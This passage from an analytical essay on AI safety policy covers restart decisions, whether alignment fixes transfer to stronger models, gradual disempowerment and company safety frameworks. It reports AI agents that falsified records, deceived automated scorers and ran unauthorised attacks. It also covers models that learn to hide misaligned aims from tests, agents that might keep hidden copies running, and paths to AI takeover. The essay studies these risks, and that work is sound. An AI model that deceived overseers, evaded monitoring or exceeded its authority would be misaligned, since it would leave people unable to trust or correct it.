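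The best way to judge a pause is by why it ended. A company that publishes its conditions for restarting and waits until it meets them is correcting course, even if that takes longer than it hoped, but one that restarts when a competitor is about to overtake it may only be waiting for public attention to fade. OpenAI says it restarted its largest run after meeting new requirements, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The pause lasted only weeks, which could mean that the repairs were quick or that competitive pressure was strong.

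Governments played a smaller part in these decisions. OpenAI, not a regulator, stopped the training and decided when to restart it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. The attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve its documents. Subpoenas may reveal facts that the company left out of its own account. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* describes calls from lawmakers in Congress for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act.

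### Yudkowsky's argument that defences come too late

Yudkowsky doubts that societies learn in time, and his comment on Kokotajlo's post gives two examples. The first is that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some people develop during long conversations with chatbots. He argued that if defensive AI stayed ahead of destructive AI, somebody should have built one before people were harmed. The second is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. He wrote that governments did not shut this research down even after Covid-19, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next threat.

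Companies released chatbots that flatter their users even though the problem was foreseeable, but they did respond to some of the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI corrected this failure after release rather than preventing it, and could do so because it still had full control of the model.

The second example is less clear. Nobody has established whether research caused the pandemic, so governments lacked the agreement about causes that usually comes before reform. The United States has also restricted some research. It suspended funding for certain experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, after accidents in government laboratories, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for the most dangerous work. The 2025 order came more than five years after the pandemic began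 and did not bind laboratories in other countries. Governments did more than Yudkowsky claims, but the delay supports his argument.

Societies have sometimes acted before a disaster. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have misread the year 2000. They knew when the failures would occur and engineers understood the fault, whereas AI developers don't know when a dangerous failure will come or what will cause it.

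### What aviation did differently

Commercial aviation is the strongest example of learning from disasters. Its fatal accident rate has fallen more than tenfold since the 1960s, even as flights have multiplied. The improvement took decades of investigation, and early fixes often failed.

In January 1954, a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean with 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. The test showed that metal fatigue was the cause, a finding that manufacturers everywhere could use. OpenAI's engineers knew more about their failure in August than the Comet's engineers knew about theirs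 in March 1954, but restarting early could still lead to another failure.

A crash near Washington in December 1974 led to a different kind of reform. A TWA airliner hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 American authorities set up a confidential system, run by NASA, that lets pilots report their mistakes with some protection from punishment. OpenAI had a similar problem within a single company, when one team saw the message board but the managers handling a later incident did not know how important it was. A shared reporting system for AI companies could spread such warnings before anyone is hurt.

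Even aviation's institutions can fail to act on a warning. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American regulators estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a fix. They let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second plane crashed less than five months later, and regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

Aviation supports the hope that people can learn from failures, but most of its reforms came after people had died, so it gives little reason to expect that people will build defences first. Aviation also had advantages that AI developers lack. Nobody can hide a crashed airliner, investigators have legal powers to examine it, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same design. Most importantly, even a crash that killed everyone on board left the rest of the world able to investigate. If societies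 prepare for a new kind of AI failure only after the first one, then q for that first failure depends on whatever defences already existed.

### Whether repairs carry over to stronger models

AI developers have less reason than aircraft manufacturers to expect a fix to keep working in later models. Metal fatigue works the same way in next year's aircraft, but each new AI model may have different abilities and may have learned different things in training.

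*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training models to consult written principles against deception before they act. This repair looked very effective. OpenAI's o3 took hidden actions against its instructions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards, and the rate for the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. But some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents were falsifying their own records while working together for days on impossible tasks. If OpenAI was still using the technique, it did not prevent this.

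Astra offers more direct evidence, because OpenAI trained it to respect limits that GPT-5.6 Sol often ignored. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with forbidden targets from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, and Astra, unlike Sol, never went after them. In another test, when a reviewing system blocked an action, Astra never tried to get around the block. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model is better aligned than Sol. A more capable model behaved better than its predecessor, which is the best evidence from 2026 that developers can learn from a failure.

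The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite result in a different test. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. Some of this difference may reflect ability rather than willingness, since a weaker model's failed attempts don't count as completed attacks, but the distinction makes no difference to the victims. The repair seems to have worked best in conditions resembling the incident that prompted it.

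A model that misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at that rate 20,000 agents would produce 600 failures. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further and rejects inferring that a model is aligned from its scores on routine tasks. That objection is fair when the scores are used as evidence about a system that could take over, but too sweeping when they are used to compare two models in familiar conditions.

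GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a model that gives up easily is less useful, but one that persists is more likely to exceed its authority. Persistence had also contributed to the July attack. Because customers will keep asking for persistent models, developers may have to fix the same problem in each generation.

### Systems that hide their failures

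The agents that attacked Hugging Face were easier to study because they wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. Cotra thinks they could easily have fooled the reviewers if that had been their aim. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and she fears that the July attack may be the last warning this clear.

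Later models may reveal less in their written reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can score better on alignment tests while this reasoning becomes harder to monitor. The Shepparton News reported that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about such monitoring, because a model may not write down its plan to break a rule.

Fixing visible failures may also teach an AI system to hide them. Suppose developers train 100 models that all share a dangerous aim, and tests expose it in 80. Retraining removes the aim from 60 of these but only teaches the other 20 to hide it. The 20 models that passed the first time still have it too. All 100 now pass, but 40 are still dangerous. The measured failure rate has fallen from 80% to zero, so the developers have no more failures to learn from until one of the 40 acts on its aim.

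In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the commenter elifland suggested that learning to evaluate alignment may matter more than learning to produce it. A misaligned AI would have to prevent people from discovering a reliable way to check its aims, which might be difficult for a system only somewhat more capable than they are. Developers can practise evaluation by giving a model a hidden aim and asking auditors to find it. Success shows that auditors can find an aim that people planted, but a more capable system might hide its own aim much better.

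## Whether many survivable failures could add up to a loss of control

People could lose control even when every failure is visible and none is very serious, if surviving each one leaves them less able to deal with the next.

Suppose society goes through twenty alignment failures, and the first has a 0.1% chance of being irrecoverable. If the chance per failure stays the same, the chance that at least one of the twenty is irrecoverable is about 2%. If the chance per failure grows by a fifth each time, the total rises to about 17%, although even the twentieth failure has only a 3% chance of being irrecoverable. If people learn from each failure, so that the chance falls by a tenth each time, the total is only 0.9%. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether failures leave a society stronger or weaker.

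The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects survivable failures to weaken society's resilience. In her scenario, as summarised in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights wear society down until it collapses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) describes a quieter process in which institutions keep working efficiently but stop serving people.

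Handing decisions to AI is not enough to cause a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence that people have no realistic way to reverse, and notes that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. For example, a company that hires an outside accountant gives up some control but can replace the accountant the next year.

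### Why institutions serve people

People explicitly control institutions when they vote, sue, give orders or choose what to buy. They also put implicit pressure on institutions that can't run without them. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a regime.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both. If AI systems do the work and fight the wars, a government loses much of its practical reason to look after its citizens. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their people's taxes, and many are less responsive to their people. Explicit control may last longer, but a vote changes little if the officials who should act on the result rely on AI systems they can't direct.

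The same could happen to culture. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out. If AI did the work, a harmful culture could flourish for much longer.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might not stop this. *Position*, a version of their argument for the machine-learning conference ICML, says decision-makers who keep people involved will lose out to those who don't. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

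None of this requires an AI system to seek power, unlike Carlsmith's long-term correlated advantage, where separate systems seize power at different times. Kulveit thinks it could happen even if each system does roughly what its developer wants. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) likewise argues that people could lose their autonomy by gradually losing skills, without any failure of alignment. If that is right, even perfectly reliable alignment would not be enough to prevent a loss of control.

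### An agency that cannot switch its system off

This process is especially dangerous for a society that relies on resilience, because it weakens the institutions that would have to find and repair AI failures.

Imagine a government agency that pays disability benefits and has 2,000 caseworkers when it introduces an AI system to decide claims. The system is faster than people and makes fewer mistakes, so the agency stops hiring, and 15% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers could keep the most urgent payments going by hand while engineers repaired the system. The agency drops below that number during the fifth year and has about 390 after ten years.

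Now suppose the system starts refusing valid claims from people with rare illnesses, because its training rewarded it for closing cases quickly. In the second year, an experienced caseworker would probably spot the pattern, and managers could switch the system off. By the tenth year, hardly anyone at the agency has decided a claim recently. Another copy of the system hears the appeals and upholds the refusals. When a journalist exposes the problem, the minister finds that switching the system off would stop payments that people live on. The government asks the supplier for a repair, but employs nobody who can check whether the repair works.

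The failure has become harder to correct over those eight years, even though the AI has not become any more capable, because the agency lost the people who could correct it.

One agency's dependence is far from a takeover, and the government could still recover by training new caseworkers or buying another company's system. Recovery would be much harder if the courts, the tax office and rival suppliers had all become dependent in the same way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people keep their votes and formal authority but can't reverse the loss, because they no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge what AI systems decide.

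Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that correction can be slow even when people still run the courts and the program is simple. From 2015, the government estimated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, and billed many of them for money they did not owe. It stopped using the method only in November 2019, after a legal challenge. Lawyers could check the arithmetic by hand, which they couldn't do with a large AI model.

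### The argument from a smooth takeoff

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a LessWrong essay by Raemon, argues that this kind of slow loss could end in human extinction. Raemon addresses people who hope for a gradual, decentralised transition of the kind Buterin wants, and grants nearly everything they ask for. Raemon assumes that experiments on near-human AI teach developers a lot about somewhat superhuman systems, that defensive technology detects and stops AI systems that try to improve themselves explosively, and that the first powerful systems are fairly kind and agree to leave the Earth to people. Raemon still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

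The reasoning comes largely from the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least a few will want to acquire as many resources as possible. Their copies will inherit that aim and gradually outnumber other digital minds. Once they have used up the solar system's unclaimed resources, they will be tempted to take the Earth, and people will be too slow and weak to stop them.

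Suppose AI systems own one thousandth of all resources and reinvest everything, and their holdings grow by 20% a year while everyone else's grow by 10%. The AI systems would own half of everything after about 79 years, or after about 29 if their holdings grew by 40% a year. They would never have to attack anyone to get there, so defences designed to detect attacks might not respond until the systems were too powerful to stop.

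The argument works only if nobody can permanently restrain the most acquisitive systems. For the first few decades in this example, they are a tiny minority, and the majority could tax them or limit how often they copy themselves. Raemon accepts that superintelligent systems might agree to do this and that it would solve the problem. But they would have to agree while the systems that cared about people were still dominant. If AI systems think thousands of times faster than people, a delay of one year would give them the equivalent of thousands of years to change.

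This is a good reason to set limits early, but a weak reason to expect extinction within decades. Raemon notes that human groups with unusually many children have not dominated culture so far, though copying software is much faster than raising children. One commenter adds that if people could defend a region of space indefinitely, they would survive but lose the rest of the universe. Raemon admits to being very uncertain about the whole argument.

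Another commenter prefers to "muddle through", because nobody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could have planned for aircraft, nuclear weapons and the internet. The commenter also fears that any authority strong enough to restrain every AI system would become a permanent tyranny. Raemon agrees that people will probably have to muddle their way to lasting safeguards, but thinks they must get there before they lose the power to impose those safeguards.

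### Whether people would notice in time

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that powerful AI could help them respond. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give them even more time.

Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. People who own companies and land would still receive income after wages disappeared, and they could have AI invest it for them. Presidents and chief executives would want honest AI advisers that would warn them if they were about to lose control. He expects power to end up with a small group, and guesses that this or a catastrophe caused by misalignment is about ten times as likely as all of humanity losing power to well-aligned AI. A small group that kept control could still correct an AI system,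 but might have little reason to correct failures that hurt only other people.

Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Officials have collected customs in the English monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend the money. Governments would likewise align their AI systems with the institution, and the person nominally in charge would be left to approve its decisions. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, and that a similar struggle with AI would look more like an ordinary takeover. The objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that people would win the struggle.

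Davidson's argument that slightly misaligned AI wouldn't stay that way matters most for iterative correction. Over the years that gradual disempowerment would take, millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were reasonably well aligned, he expects they would make their successors better aligned. If they sabotaged the work, people would face the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. He assumes that people would see the remaining misalignment as a problem and want to fix it.

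The best evidence on that assumption comes from ordinary chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI could distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, the AI confirmed users' belief that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote every message in a romantic relationship, and some users later regretted sending them.

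The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. These riskier conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, and a change in which users left ratings might explain the trend.

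Training the next model to produce conversations that users like could reinforce this behaviour instead of correcting it. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher. This is a problem for Davidson's argument, because people can't be relied on to correct a failure they enjoy. But the study covers individual users of one company's chatbot and mostly measures the potential for harm. It does not show that institutions are losing the ability to correct AI.

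### Whether people would resist

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for including the feedback that worsens a loss of control but leaving out the feedback that could stop it. People who lose their jobs or their influence tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also argues that Europe, China and the United States will probably adopt AI in different ways, so a failure in one could warn the others.

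This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but resistance depends on leverage, which AI may remove. The writers' strike worked because studios needed writers. A strike by people whose work AI can already do costs their employer very little. The machine-breakers, whose work the new machines could do, had little lasting effect on mechanisation. Protest is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is small and fewer people feel a need to protest. Jedlička also expects resistance to bring serious social conflict, which could damage the institutions that have to deal with AI failures.

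### Keeping the ability to correct

Some forms of resilience address this danger. The benefits agency could keep 1,000 caseworkers and have them decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the AI's answer. If the agency received a million claims a year, they would decide 50,000. If the AI wrongly refused 2% of all claims, that sample would include about 1,000 wrongful refusals, enough for managers to notice the pattern. The caseworkers would also stay in practice, so the agency could still switch the AI off.

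Not every skill is worth preserving. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing the ability to navigate by the stars does little harm to someone with GPS. But a society needs to keep the skills to notice that an AI system is wrong and to manage without it while it is being repaired.

Distributing authority helps in a similar way. A court with its own technical staff can overrule the agency, and a second supplier gives the government an alternative, provided the two suppliers' systems don't share the same flaws. These precautions cost money every year and seem wasteful while the AI works well. A company that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't, so governments would probably have to require them of everyone.

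Carlsmith expects people to need AI defenders, but these could make the problem worse, because each would be one more system that people can't switch off. Defenses such as air filters and manual valves don't create this dependence.

### A stricter limit on small, persistent misalignment

If failures weaken society, alignment has to be more reliable than the harm from each failure suggests. In the opening example, where q grows by a fifth with each failure, nine failures carry about the same total risk as twenty would if q stayed constant. To stay within a 2% limit, developers would have to make failures less than half as frequent.

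A small bias shared by every copy of a system is also more dangerous than its error rate suggests. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but a tendency to flatter users or favour further automation pushes millions of decisions in the same direction. If each year AI began making 3% of the decisions still left to people, then after fifty years people would be making only about 22% of the decisions they make now, though no single year's change would seem alarming. This shift would be harmless if people could regain control of those decisions, but otherwise very dangerous.

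The limit on a system's errors should therefore depend partly on how the system affects people's ability to correct it. An AI that decides benefit claims can be allowed some mistakes as long as people hear the appeals. An AI that hears the appeals needs a stricter limit, even if it is the same model and errs no more often, because its errors can hide mistakes made in the original decisions.

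## Whether resilience is allowed to set the safety standard

None of the main safety frameworks sets an alignment standard that changes with the measured strength of society's defences, though regulators might take this approach if those defences could lower the reliability that alignment needs. AI companies and the EU give outside defences some weight when they assess the risk of misuse, but very little when they assess the risk of misalignment. The companies are also more willing to relax their standards because a competitor is careless than because society is well prepared.

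### Outside defences and misuse

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for misuse and misalignment. A system reaches one of the misuse thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic thinks the developer should then make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe.

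Outside defences could strengthen that argument, because a pathogen that spreads poorly through filtered air is less likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic expects the argument to depend on restricting the model, catching users who break the rules and preventing theft, all of which the developer controls.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives recovery a more explicit role. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would treat a model that could help create a highly dangerous new pathogen as "Critical", and its explanation mentions that society has few safeguards against such a pathogen.

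Better vaccines would weaken that reason but would not change the threshold, because OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Hospitals' preparedness does not affect that measurement. If a model reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It would also contribute to pandemic preparedness, but this would not make the standard more lenient.

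Google DeepMind came closer to counting on society's defences in its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. When explaining how closely to guard a model that could automate cyberattacks, it took into account that cybersecurity might adapt as such abilities spread.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it propose their own limit on acceptable risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. The code lists the balance between attack and defence as one of the sources of risk they should consider, so a company could take better defences into account. But companies must define their risk levels mainly by what the model can do.

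OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the AI Act covers. It notes that OpenAI's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so one model may have to meet two standards.

### Outside defences and misalignment

OpenAI would accept several kinds of argument that a model could not cause severe harm through misalignment. The model might be unable to act alone, or it might have good values or follow instructions reliably. People and other AI systems might oversee it well enough to stop it, or it might lack the access it needs. These arguments all concern the model and its immediate surroundings, so greater societal resilience, such as better backup generators in a city, would not strengthen any of them.

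Anthropic's misalignment test comes closer to accounting for q, the chance that an alignment failure is irrecoverable. To pass, developers would have to show that their systems will not carry out sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model would not fail for deleting a week of research if engineers could restore the files, but it might fail for secretly changing how its successor was trained, even if nobody noticed any damage for months.

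Under this test, failures are acceptable if people can undo them, but the ability to do so comes mostly from inside the company. Anthropic observes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, so its suggested safeguards include code review, monitoring and limits on what each system can access. In 2025, Google DeepMind similarly proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning once the model could undermine human control.

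Anthropic would demand stronger evidence once AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or had dramatically accelerated AI progress. By then AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind its safety assessments, so it wants assessors to consider whether those systems may have manipulated the evidence.

The clearest case of outside defences affecting a precaution against misalignment dates from November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives three reasons for training the company's most advanced models without live internet access: the state of alignment research, the state of monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. If the world's servers were harder to break into, the third reason would be weaker, but so far poor resilience has made the precaution stricter.

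OpenAI also depends heavily on isolation during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies a similar rule, that a system needs more reliable alignment as it gains the means to do harm.

None of this establishes how reliable alignment must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company for generally not specifying the level of assurance its safeguards must provide. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but without a figure or a detailed standard of proof, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had lowered its standard because it trusted society's defences. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or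 reaching the Critical thresholds.

### Relaxing the standard because of competitors

OpenAI would consider weakening its safeguards if another company released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to conclude that weakening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the other company.

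Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. If it has a clear lead, it now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case. If its competitors all have strong protections, it promises to delay until it matches them. Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

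If Anthropic relies on comparisons with other companies, it must still report when it considers the absolute risk of its own models significant. If the comparison plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve that decision. These checks are useful, but a competitor's recklessness does not make Anthropic's failures more survivable.

Suppose other companies' systems already carry a 5% risk of irrecoverable catastrophe. A new system with an independent 1% risk would raise the total to about 5.9%. Its developer could justify that increase on safety grounds only if continuing to compete reduced the risk from the other companies' systems to about 4%, perhaps through better research or regulation. Anthropic hopes to have this kind of influence, but it cannot show that it does by comparing itself with competitors. It thinks third parties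 should ultimately decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes the best-developed proposal for linking AI policy to society's preparations. She observes that the most capable models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any particular ability falls quickly. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

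She therefore doubts that governments could keep dangerous abilities from criminals indefinitely. She compares the attempt to controlling nuclear weapons if building them took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare for attacks they know are coming. They might train water company staff, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA or plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Many of these measures don't require AI. She offers them as examples and says experts should choose the actual measures.

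Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and forecasters can lengthen it by identifying a dangerous ability before any model has it. Suppose defenders need two years to prepare for a new kind of attack. If forecasters see it coming six months ahead and criminals get the ability a year after it first appears, defenders have only 18 months. Forecasting the ability three months earlier and delaying release by another three months would give defenders the full two years.

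But a misaligned system in the laboratory where the ability first appears has that ability as soon as anyone does. In the original example, defenders would have 18 months to prepare for criminals but only six to prepare for that system. Delaying release would not give them more time to prepare for the system, which could act without being released. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

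Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have a lot of experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves, so she is less hopeful that adaptation would work in that case.

A buffer could still help against misaligned systems from slower developers. If the leading company's system turned out to be aligned, people could use it to find and repair software flaws before a slower, less careful company had a system equally good at exploiting them. This would lower q for the slower company's system but not for the leading company's.

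Even for misuse, the buffer may be too short. In 2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by only months, while the backlog of reported flaws in open-source software would have taken years to clear. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. One reader added that defenders also have to build the latest models into working systems before they can use them.

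### Staged release in practice

OpenAI used a form of adaptation buffer with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and argued that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days later, it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders.

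The decision seems to have depended on safeguards around the model rather than on whether banks and hospitals were ready. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on further filters and account monitoring to catch such cases.

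Strict safeguards can also slow defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate security work at first. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI presents wider access for trusted defenders as part of building resilience. A government that wanted a longer buffer would also have to keep the tools from attackers while getting them to thousands of small organisations.

The staging applied only to misuse. OpenAI treats misaligned action as a separate danger that begins during development.

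### What governments and foundations are paying for

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases, without specifying how much would go to each. It compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up to protect banks, hospitals and power grids after the internet spread.

Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it can spend more on defences as the company becomes more valuable, which is useful if the danger grows at the same time. But the stake also gives the foundation a financial interest in OpenAI's success, and OpenAI would benefit from more lenient safety standards. The foundation would therefore be a poor judge of whether its spending justified relaxing them.

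Public money has come in much smaller amounts. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) announced an £8.5 million programme for research on protecting society from AI, with initial grants of up to £200,000. Putting air filters in England's care homes would cost roughly 18 times as much as the whole programme, though governments may learn from the research which equipment is worth buying.

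The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 supports resilience work because developers' safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. That is a reason to add resilience to other protections, but not to weaken those protections.

The clearest results so far come from the early-access cyber programmes, which have found and repaired flaws. To justify a more lenient alignment standard, a regulator would need to know how much those repairs had lowered q. Exercises could provide better evidence if defenders had to regain control of a realistic network from a capable AI attacker without knowing its methods in advance. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers of similar ability.

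### Whether better protection invites more risk

Risk compensation happens when people who feel safer take more risks and so lose some or all of the benefit of the protection. It is a form of moral hazard if somebody else bears part of the added risk. For example, an AI company might spend less time testing its models because it expects governments and hospitals to cope with any failures.

Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of AI capabilities as given. This is useful for comparing defences, but it assumes that developers don't change their behaviour in response to them. If better defences encourage companies to release riskier systems, those defences will help less than the comparison suggests.

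The table shows what could happen to 1,000 independent systems if q fell from 10% to 1%. As before, p is the chance that a system has an alignment failure.

| Situation | p | q | Expected irrecoverable failures | Expected survivable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defences improve | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Better defences, same alignment | 0.5% | 1% | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| Better defences, ten times as many failures | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 49.5 |

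If developers accept ten times as many failures, they cancel the whole reduction in catastrophic risk, and society faces eleven times as many survivable failures as before. If failures become only three times as frequent, catastrophic risk still falls by 70%.

Overconfidence would make an irrecoverable failure more likely. If developers thought q had fallen to a tenth of its old value when it had only halved, and let failures become ten times as frequent, the risk would be five times as high as before.

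The greatest danger comes from systems that the new defences can't stop, because the defences may lead companies to align those systems less reliably. Suppose a company relaxes its alignment methods because society can now survive failures by its current systems, and p rises from 0.5% to 5%. If the company uses the same methods on a system with q at 100%, the risk from that system also rises tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%.

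### Evidence from cars and banks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He thought safer cars had saved some of the people inside them, but drivers had responded by driving more dangerously, which killed more pedestrians. Later research found a much smaller change in how people drove. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states over time and found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that people who wore them drove less carefully.

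A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s found stronger compensation among drivers with anti-lock brakes, which help them keep control when they brake hard. Their taxis had about as many accidents as those without the brakes, and observers found that these drivers took more risks. The brakes helped drivers go faster, which they wanted to do, whereas a seat belt helps only in a crash.

This difference suggests that developers are more likely to compensate for a protection by taking more risks if they notice it and can profit from it. Air filters in a distant city don't change an engineer's daily work, but a reliable way to contain rogue agents could let a company run riskier experiments every day. OpenAI's July 2026 test relied on isolation while some other safeguards were switched off. It shows how trust in one protection can lead people to remove another, though it isn't evidence that feeling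 safe made the company careless.

Bank deposit insurance is a closer comparison, because bankers can profit from risks while other people bear part of the cost. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that formal deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Later research on the 2008 financial crisis found that generous insurance was associated with riskier banks before the crisis but greater stability during it.

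We can't infer from these results how much AI developers would compensate. Drivers mostly risk their own lives, and countries that insure deposits differ in many other ways from those that don't. AI developers would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which may make them more careful than bankers, though competition may make them less careful. The evidence shows that compensation can range from negligible to complete, depending on incentives and supervision.

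### Why resilience is still worth having

The strongest reply to the moral-hazard objection is that people benefit from resilience whether or not alignment succeeds. If every AI system were aligned, clean air would still prevent disease and repaired software would still stop criminals. If alignment failed, the same measures might give people a chance to stop the system and try again. Similarly, the possibility that some power companies might become careless is not a good reason for hospitals to give up their generators.

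This reply justifies building the defences but not relaxing the alignment standard in return. Governments could reduce the moral hazard by keeping the standard unchanged when defences improve, and changing it only after the defences have been independently tested against systems of similar ability. Current frameworks partly achieve this by excluding most outside defences from their misalignment tests.

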